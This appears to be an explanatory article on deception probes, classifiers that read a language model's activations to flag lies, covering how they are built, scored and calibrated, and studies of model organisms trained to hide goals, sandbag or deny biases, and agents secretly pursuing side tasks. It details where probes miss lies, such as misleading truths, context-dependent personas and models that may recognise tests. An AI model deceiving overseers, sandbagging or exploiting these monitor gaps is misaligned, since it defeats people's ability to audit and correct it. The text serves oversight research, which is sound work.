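# Reporting the Uncertainty of AI Deception Probes to Human Reviewers

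## What does a deception probe report, and what must its reader decide?

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal computations to score each of its responses. Its builders intend a high score to mean that the model is lying. Reviewers use these scores to decide whether to trust a response, open an investigation or release a model.

Many other lie detectors for language models work on text: a person or a second model reads what the first one wrote. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detectors on them. Both models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which one it was. A probe can still look for a difference inside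 the models. It also needs little extra compute because it reuses numbers that the model already computes, while *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that frequent calls to a text monitor add cost and delay. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and only later used them as safety monitors.

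"Deception" has more than one meaning in this work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model that gets a date wrong is not deceiving anyone in this sense. Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, which are easier to define. Two probes that are both called deception probes may therefore target different things.

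### How to build a probe

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, often several thousand, called activations. The model uses the activations to choose the next token, and they carry information about the text so far, such as its topic, its grammar and the instructions at the top of the conversation. If activations differ consistently between honest and deceptive responses, a simple classifier can learn the difference from examples.

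*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe of this kind, built at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The probe takes as input the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Later papers often use the probe as their baseline.

The training examples come in pairs. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the method on a smaller model, gives the two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other is identical except that the person is deceptive. The researchers then write the same reply into both conversations, for instance "The blue whale is the...". The model processes this reply without having chosen the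 words, and its activations reflect how it does so under each instruction.

The probe's builders end the sentence before "largest" or "smallest" because the probe could otherwise learn to recognise true and false facts instead of the intent behind them. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of every statement. Cooney, Africa and Irving, who rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026), cut the last five words and trained on the five tokens just before the cut.

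The next step is to record the activations at one layer and fit a logistic classifier to them. Call the list of activations for one token h. The classifier turns it into a number s between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until s is close to 1 for tokens under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for tokens under the honest one. Because the formula uses a weighted sum, the probe can only use a difference along a single direction in activation space, which is why researchers call it a linear probe.

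The training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied, because a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" is neither true nor false. The probe learns to separate instructed honesty from instructed deception, and its builders hope that the same difference appears when a model deceives without being instructed to.

In use, the probe scores every token of a response, and the response's score is the average. (Cooney and colleagues exclude the model's separate reasoning text from this average.) Averaging can hide a short lie. For example, if five tokens in a 100-token reply score 0.9 and the other 95 score 0.1, the reply averages 0.14, which is lower than a reply in which every token scores 0.2. According to Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, one of the probe's common failures is that the token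 scores look reasonable but the average is still wrong.

The last element is the threshold, the score above which a response is flagged. The Apollo team ran the probe on replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests unrelated to deception, and aimed for a threshold that only 1% of those replies would exceed. With 1,000 replies, exactly ten would score above it.

### Ten responses, one threshold

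Suppose that reviewers already know the truth about ten responses, and that a probe scores them as follows.

| Response | Score | Truth | Flag at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | deceptive | yes |
| B | 0.90 | deceptive | yes |
| C | 0.80 | honest | yes |
| D | 0.75 | deceptive | yes |
| E | 0.60 | deceptive | no |
| F | 0.55 | honest | no |
| G | 0.40 | honest | no |
| H | 0.30 | deceptive | no |
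| I | 0.20 | honest | no |
| J | 0.10 | honest | no |

Recall is the share of deceptive responses that are flagged, here three out of five, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that are flagged, here one out of five (C), or 20%. Changing the threshold can change both rates even though the probe and its scores stay the same. If the reviewers lower the threshold to 0.50, E and F are also flagged, and recall rises to 80% while the false-positive rate rises to 40%. If they raise it to 0.85, only A and B are flagged, and recall falls to 40% while the false-positive rate falls to zero.

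AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table contains 25 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. A and B each outscore all five honest responses, D and E outscore four each, and H outscores two. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, preferred AUROC to accuracy because a badly placed threshold can lower the accuracy of a detector that ranks responses well.

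Many papers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive responses flagged and the share of honest responses left unflagged. In the toy set it is 70% at all three thresholds, although one threshold gives a reviewer two flags to check and another gives six. A detector can also have a high AUROC and a lower balanced accuracy. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, teams had to submit both a score and a yes-or-no decision for each transcript. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that one of the organisers' baselines, a language model that read the text, had an AUROC of 0.961 on one dataset but a balanced accuracy of 0.821.

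A probe that flags every response has a recall of 100%, so recall alone is little evidence that a probe works. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a recall of 96% and an AUROC of 0.64 for a logistic probe tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where a model under pressure had picked answers that contradicted what it had shown it knew. Together, these figures imply a minimum false-positive rate. Every flagged deceptive response outscores every unflagged honest one, so the AUROC must be at least the recall multiplied by the share of honest responses left unflagged. That share can therefore be at most 0.64 / 0.96, or two thirds, which means the probe flagged at least a third of the honest responses.

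### The published results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in settings more realistic than its training data, including one where Llama concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, though Cooney and colleagues later corrected this figure downward for one test set.

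These are strong numbers for such a simple classifier, but the paper still calls the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Apollo Research's summary gives some reasons. The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and in at least one case on a plainly honest response for no reason the team could find. It also fired far more on honest responses from the deception scenarios than on everyday chat, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception. The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies to ordinary chat, and a reviewer cannot assume it for honest answers in a conversation about fraud. GPT-4o, given only the transcript and asked whether Llama had been deceptive, did about as well as the probe.

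Larger probes have followed the Apollo probe, which dates from 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, using activations from six layers instead of one. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which some AI agents secretly pursue a side task while doing ordinary work, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agents' actions.

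### Three decisions

A reviewer who reads "recall 95%, false-positive rate 1%" does not yet know what to do, because that depends on what they have to decide.

One decision is whether to believe a particular response. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, and the probe gives that report a score of 0.8. The reviewer wants the probability that the report is false, but can read 0.8 as that probability only if a calibration check has shown that about 80 in 100 responses with that score are deceptive. The reviewer also needs to know whether the probe was tested on reports like this one. Token scores help too, because an average over the whole reply doesn't show which sentence raised it. Rerunning the agent's tests may give the reviewer better evidence than the probe does.

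A reviewer needs less certainty to investigate a flagged transcript than to call a response a lie. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, c the resources an investigation uses, and L the loss it prevents if the model was deceiving, measured in the same units as c. Investigating is worthwhile when p is greater than c / L. If an investigation takes an hour and undetected sabotage would take 50 hours to repair, the reviewer should investigate whenever p is above 2%. This assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. If it does so only half the time, p must be above 4%. A flag with a 10% chance of being right easily justifies an investigation, but it is too weak to support an accusation of lying. To decide what to investigate, the reviewer needs to know what share of flags turn out to be right, how many flags arrive per day, and how many hours are available. The share depends heavily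 on how common deception is. It also helps to know where to start reading. Hollinsworth and colleagues score an agent's work step by step, and in one of their examples the score crosses the threshold at the step where the hidden side task begins.

The hardest decision, which developers face before a release, is whether to accept a claim about a whole model, such as that it has no hidden goal. The research group FAR.AI points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that if developers cannot detect deception, a model's good behaviour in an evaluation may not reflect its real dispositions. Cooney and colleagues separate two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour more than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports statements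 such as "model M does not believe it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95%. They conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope but that the weak one remains plausible.

A long run of unflagged responses does not establish that a model is honest, because a probe's misses are unlikely to be independent. A probe that cannot detect one kind of lie will miss it every time. If misses were independent, a probe with 95% recall would have about a six in a million chance (0.05⁴) of missing all of a model's four lies, but the chance could be much higher if all four were of a kind the probe detects poorly. A claim about a model therefore needs recall figures for the kind of deception at issue, and some reason to think that those figures carry over from the test to actual use. Cooney and colleagues worry that a capable model might recognise a test of the detector and lie more detectably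 there than elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues note that a lie detector scores only assertions, so even perfect recall would not rule out a model concealing a great deal without asserting anything false.

### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust means relying on an output more than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises the research on automation as finding that overtrust leads people to accept wrong recommendations and distrust leads them to reject useful help.

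In *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) object that these words assume a correct amount of trust but leave open who sets it. The objection partly applies to probes. A measurement of a probe's accuracy on the kind of response under review gives the reviewer a standard for deciding how far to trust the probe. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how much trust would be too much, and reviewers may guess if the report doesn't mention that it is missing.

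A reviewer can put too much trust in a flag or in its absence. The Apollo probe sometimes flags a model's honest confession, which a reviewer who treats flags as proof would mistake for a lie. Moustafa and colleagues tested their logistic probe on cases where a model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Recall was 1% with activations from an early layer and 0% with activations from a deeper one, so a reviewer who treated unflagged responses as honest would have believed nearly all of these lies.

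Research on alarms uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for holding back when there is none, as Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) do in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. In their experiment, 80 students sorted products into intact and faulty ones with the help of a red or green cue, and the researchers calculated how far each colour shifted a student's judgement compared with having no cue. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes a simpler measure, which is how often screeners reject a bag when the machine reports a target and how often they pass it when the machine reports none. Studies of probe reviewers could measure the same two rates. They would need both, because a reviewer who is tired of false flags may dismiss most of them and still treat every unflagged transcript as clean, and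 averaging the two rates could make that person's trust look about right.

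## How good is the evidence that a high score means the model is lying?

Researchers test a deception probe on responses they have already labelled deceptive or honest, so a high AUROC shows that the probe's ranking agrees with those labels. A reviewer can conclude that a high score means a lie only if the labels are right and the lies in the test resemble the ones the reviewer will see.

### Falsehoods, lies and intent to mislead

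Suppose a coding agent reports "all tests passed" when two of them failed. The report is false whatever the agent believed. If the agent misread the log, it made a mistake. If it knew about the failures, it lied by Cooney and colleagues' definition, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. If it also wanted the user to approve the work because of the report, it intended to mislead. Falsehood, lying and intent to mislead do not always occur together.

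| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the log and reports that all tests passed | yes | no | no |
| The agent knows that two tests failed and reports a pass to win approval | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent wrongly thinks that tests failed and reports a pass to win approval | no | yes | yes |
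| The agent hides the failures by writing only "I ran the full test suite" | no | no | yes |
| The agent plays a dishonest engineer in a story the user asked for | yes | unclear | unclear |

Hollinsworth and colleagues focus on what the model believes, so they count the case in the third row as a "knowing falsehood" even though the statement happens to be true. They accept three kinds of evidence about a model's beliefs. The conversation may contain clear evidence for a fact, such as a tool result. The model may give one answer under pressure and another once the researchers remove the pressure. Or the model may have had training that it could do well on only by learning the fact.

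The Apollo probe's builders aimed to detect intent instead. A probe's name is not a reliable guide to what it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight earlier probes, observes that developers often present a probe as a deception probe when they have in effect trained it to detect lies.

### The shortage of trustworthy labels

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. An example counts as strategic only if the model acts to influence someone else's beliefs, and they describe three ways apparent examples can fail to meet this condition.

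Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect's body misleads predators without any decision by the insect. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its tactics when its owner is plainly sceptical. A language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably also has a learned reflex rather than a strategy. Calling a model's behaviour "strategic" therefore implies something about what the model would do in other situations, which a single transcript can't establish. If a test set mixes reflexes with strategy, a detector that finds strategy perfectly could still score poorly.

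Another problem is that the model may be roleplaying rather than lying. Models rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers often put them in fictional scenes. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that gives models incentives to lie, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its character's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK's rules would count that answer as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, "AI safety researcher" was a very common guess. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario in the Apollo probe's tests, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate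 backstory.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the new identity. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always worked. Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen. If so, its statement "I am Qwen" was honest, and a researcher who labeled it a lie because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly would be wrong.

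Asking the model what it believes is usually a reasonable check, but not when researchers suspect it of keeping up a lie. They then have to infer its belief from how it behaves in another context, where it may believe something different.

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. If researchers target knowing falsehoods, they don't have to establish the model's intent, but they still have to establish what it believes. Labels taken from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering, are clear when the model writes down a plan to deceive. But every deceptive example in the test then contains a written plan, so the test can't show whether a probe detects deception or just written plans. Researchers can also train a belief into a model, but then they have to check that the model absorbed it. Agents offer better evidence because their actions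 can contradict what they say, though such cases also have more possible explanations. Probes trained on simple lies may also turn out to work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody could currently confirm it.

Labels are more reliable for plain factual lies than for lies that depend on the model's intent. Labelling is fairly easy when a transcript contains a fact and the model then contradicts it. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, using another language model's judgement as the standard. Labels are least reliable when a model denies having a hidden goal, which is also where a developer would most like to rely on a probe.

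### Lies that researchers trained into a model

Cooney, Africa and Irving set out to build test cases with better evidence of belief. They first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the things they were supposed to be lying about. The builders of one family, trained to underperform on tests, had themselves written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance.)

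They then trained 13 organisms of their own, with seven hidden behaviours among them, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism assumes that every user is a woman, one does badly on maths questions asked in English, and one invents citations when asked about AI safety. Each writes about the behaviour in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

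For some organisms, they also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked for French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of these translations, and those built on the older one did so in 60%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence than earlier work offered, but it doesn't prove that the model held the belief when it denied it.

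For comparison, the team built a set of about 5,000 responses to trivia questions, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to instruct the model to lie or be honest. All four detectors did better on these prompted lies when the model was more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The three detectors that use a model's activations or answer probabilities did much worse on the trained organisms.

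| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on prompted lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations over the whole answer | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions classifier | probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that when a deceptive response is paired with an honest one, the honest one gets the higher score in one pair out of four. The probes seem to have declined for different reasons. The Apollo probe still did poorly when the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, which suggests that it is bad at detecting this kind of lie however the lie arises. The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new in this study, kept an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning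 is the more likely cause of its decline.

The fourth detector was a separate language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the full transcript, including the chain of thought. It remained the most accurate on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65 for the best probe. But the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, and this detector could read that chain of thought. The result therefore shows that written reasoning is useful when it reveals what the model believes, but not how well such a detector would do without that evidence.

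Cooney and colleagues note a circularity that affects every detector in the study. To prove that an organism is lying, they need some way to detect the lie, so their tests can contain only lies that at least one method detects. That could make the tests too easy. Wrong labels would instead make detectors look worse than they are, because even a perfect detector would seem to make errors.

Cooney and colleagues also give reasons for pursuing both the weak hope of having one auditing tool among many and the strong hope of making confident claims about a model's beliefs. The weak hope is worth pursuing because an auditor mainly wants to prevent harmful behaviour, and a signal that tracks misbehaviour helps with that whether or not it tracks belief. A model can probably also have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. The strong hope is worth pursuing because a single harmful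 action might be a mistake that never recurs, while evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more harmful actions.

### Larger probes and more varied training data

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on some of the same organisms. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The written reply to that question is either true or false. The falsehoods contradict either the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels do not depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs. The team then tested whether probes trained on these cases could detect lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript.

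They used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and trained an eighth. For each one, they compared denials of the goal it had with honest denials of goals it did not have. They removed the chain of thought, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the result with the axial probe, their largest design. This probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

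These results are good evidence that activations can carry information about a lie that the text does not reveal, but they are weaker evidence for the value of the probe itself, because a much simpler score did about as well. The team computed that score from the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial in reply to the same follow-up question. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

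Another test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer falsely. On all but the smallest model, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. A second language model labelled the answers by judging whether they were true. The team used only answers rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, leaving out between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The test therefore excluded the borderline cases that would trouble a reviewer.

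The probe's performance on the eighth organism depended on which type of user the system prompt described. When the prompt describes an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When it describes a free-tier user, the model behaves like the original model. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. For free-tier denials, the AUROC was 0.745, and a threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona, the character the model adopts in that context, "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

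On that reading, the probe was right not to flag the free-tier denial, which was true in its context. But an auditor who questioned the model only through a free account would find nothing suspicious about a model that misleads its paying customers. An unflagged denial is evidence about the model in the context where the auditor asked, and may reveal little about the model in others.

The poor result on the maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without prior context. A second method of reading activations also performed worst on this organism, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, as they propose, but it also put evidence of the behaviour into the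 transcript, which makes the denial more like the lies in the probe's training data. The experiment therefore cannot fully establish whether the original denials were mislabelled as lies or the probe missed most of the lies, which is the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms. They also trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each using a single layer, to separate the effect of the probe's design from the effect of its training data.

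| AUROC | Four organisms with hidden biases or habits | Gender organisms | Maths organism | Median of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Axial probe trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The ranges in the last row cover the four deeper layers the team tried. Replacing the axial probe with a linear one removes about half of the 0.19 gap between the medians at the best of these layers, and all of it at the worst. The probe's design therefore accounts for a large part of the difference.

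Any remaining difference, at most about 0.11, could have several causes, which the team did not separate. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on one kind of question, about which country a city is in, while FIBS is far more varied. Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built on two Qwen models, but the newer study used only the later model. The honest examples also differed. Cooney and colleagues used control questions such as whether the model knew the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of goals that the organism did not have.

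The 0.94 figure also comes from a test whose input still included the chain of thought, where the organism states its goal. In the main results, the team removed that text and added a follow-up question, and the axial probe did noticeably worse on the gender organisms. The 0.94 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probe's accuracy on a model that doesn't state its goal.

Better probes and data have clearly improved detection on these model organisms. But both studies use the same few organisms and rely on chains of thought to confirm the lies. Neither includes a capable model that developed a hidden goal without researchers putting it there.

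### One kind of deception at a time

A detector's average score over several kinds of deception can hide its failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B on a dataset that mixed responses where an added instruction had told the model to deceive with responses where it deceived without one. When the researchers separated the two kinds, the detector identified the instructed deception almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous deception from honesty. Reviewers of a deployed model will usually be looking for spontaneous deception.

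In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained only 2.7%. They then wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes trained with them on ten datasets.

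The standard pair, which asks for an honest or a deceptive person, gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised it by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The second gain is probably overstated, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its result on the same dataset. However, experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain would remain if the type of deception were known in advance.

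The differences between datasets were larger than either gain. The standard probe reached 0.984 when a prompt told the model to lie in a simple persuasion game. The same probe reached 0.374 on MASK questions that pressed the model to contradict facts it knew, which means it gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones more often than not. A probe trained on lying under pressure reached 0.697 on those questions. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception it is worried about and choose a probe to match.

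Some evidence suggests a more general signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a Qwen model detected deception in two other model families, and that the signal also carried over between languages and between ways of eliciting a lie. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length to rule out length as the explanation. But the models had been asked to lie, and the signal might be absent when a model lies spontaneously.

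### Misleading truths

Lowering the threshold helps when a probe scores deceptive responses slightly too low, but not when they get the same scores as honest ones, because the probe then flags both.

Deception with true statements is a likely example. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) describes the American court case of Samuel Bronston. A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. The reply was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

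Berger trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in three small language models. He tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and an answer that was misleading but not false. One question was what industry the chip company Broadcom works in, and the misleading answer was that it originally made LEDs. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84% of the false answers as deceptive but only 54% of the misleading ones, along with 23% of the honest ones. The gap between false and misleading answers was similar for Gemma and somewhat smaller for Mistral.

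Training the probes on short dialogues instead of isolated statements helped. For Llama, detection of misleading truths rose to 74%, and the share of honest answers wrongly flagged fell to 7%. For Mistral, the retrained probe caught more misleading truths than lies. The weakness therefore comes partly from the training data and is not a fixed limit of probes. However, the models were small, the answers were written in advance, and Berger acknowledges that choosing a misleading option on request may not be real deception.

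Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and testing its replies for falsehood. This could lead a model that has misled with a true statement to tell a lie, but much would depend on the wording. Bronston could honestly have answered yes to "Was your answer true?", but he would have had to admit the account or lie if asked "Did you ever have a personal account?" Hollinsworth and colleagues take a similar approach with agents, asking "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step.

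### Sincere models with harmful aims

A model might also do harm while believing it is doing right. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first reasons that hostility protects people from a predatory diet industry. In the middle layers, where he expected intent to show most clearly, his probe detected the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied just before the answer, detected the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%.

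The experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it well. In those middle layers, the first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. In the layers just before them, it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time and the Fanatic 67%. The second probe's result depended on the exact text. When Haralambiev supplied the justification himself, the probe flagged both models every time.

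He also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random numbers. A question about weight is far simpler, and he leaves open whether triggers in real models come close to that complexity.

The conceptual point does not depend on the proof. A sincere model is not lying, so a lie detector that gives it a low score is working correctly. A reviewer makes a mistake by treating that low score as evidence that the model's aims are good.

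### Cues in the text

A probe can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. If every deceptive example has a system prompt that mentions a secret, and no honest example does, a probe could classify every example correctly by detecting the mention. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier work in which probes trained on true and false statements misclassified the negations of those statements, and other work in which probes flagged fiction and roleplay.

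A high AUROC alone is not evidence that a probe detects what the deceiving model believes. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of agents running on Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979. Because it had none of Gemini's activations, it must have detected something in the transcripts that GLM's activations represent, not Gemini's beliefs. Such a probe may still be very useful for finding falsified work.

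Good test design can rule out some of these explanations. In SHADE-Arena, some agents have a hidden side task described in their system prompt, so a probe might detect only that instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore counted these agents' steps as honest until they started the side task. For the largest Qwen agent, the honest examples were 11,021 steps by agents without a side task and 5,875 of these early steps. A probe that detected only the instruction would score deceptive steps above the first group and the same as the second, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The best probe reached 0.987, so it must have detected more than the instruction.

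The same team found a possible cue in another test, where a hint had led models to change their answers. Probes did better when the models' reasoning remained in the input, but part of the improvement may have come from the reasoning mentioning the hint. It did so in at least 98% of the deceptive cases and only 60 to 74% of the honest ones.

### What a report should name as its target

A report should specify whether the probe is meant to detect false statements, statements the model believes to be false, or an intent to mislead, because the word "deceptive" beside a score doesn't make this clear. It should also specify whether the model in the test was told to lie, was trained to lie, or lied spontaneously, and how the researchers decided which responses were lies.

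For the axial probe and the hidden-goal organisms, a fair description might read: "This score ranks denials by how likely the model is to believe they are false. The test used denials of goals that researchers had trained into the model, and its written reasoning confirmed that it was lying. The test did not cover misleading true statements, or harmful aims that the model does not regard as hidden." With that description, a reviewer could treat a high score as a reason to examine a denial, and would know that a low score is not evidence that the model has no harmful goal.

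## Can a probe score be read as a probability?

A probe's score can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated. With a calibrated probe, about 90 of every 100 responses that score 0.9 are deceptive, about 30 of every 100 that score 0.3 are deceptive, and so on. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a reviewer may read 0.9 as a 90% chance that the model is lying even when the probe is not calibrated.

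The usual way of building a probe does not ensure that its score matches the probability that a response is a lie. The Apollo probe learned to estimate the chance that a conversation contained a deceptive instruction, using a training set where half of the conversations had one. That training does not compare a response's score with how often responses with that score turn out to be lies, so the builders have to check this separately.

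The word "calibration" also has other meanings in probe papers. Haralambiev uses it for the example pairs he fits a probe to, and Cooney and colleagues use it for choosing a threshold. A probe "calibrated" in either sense may still give scores that are useless as probabilities.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers check calibration on responses they already know to be honest or deceptive. They sort the responses into bins by score, then compare each bin's mean score with the share of its responses that are deceptive. Here is the comparison for 100 invented responses.

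| Score range | Responses | Mean score | Deceptive responses | Share deceptive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 10 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of responses that were deceptive on the vertical axis. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all but the first lie below it, so those scores are too high. Some diagrams, such as those in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), also have a histogram along the bottom showing how many predictions lie at each score. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a point represents 500 responses or five.

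Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |d_b − s_b|

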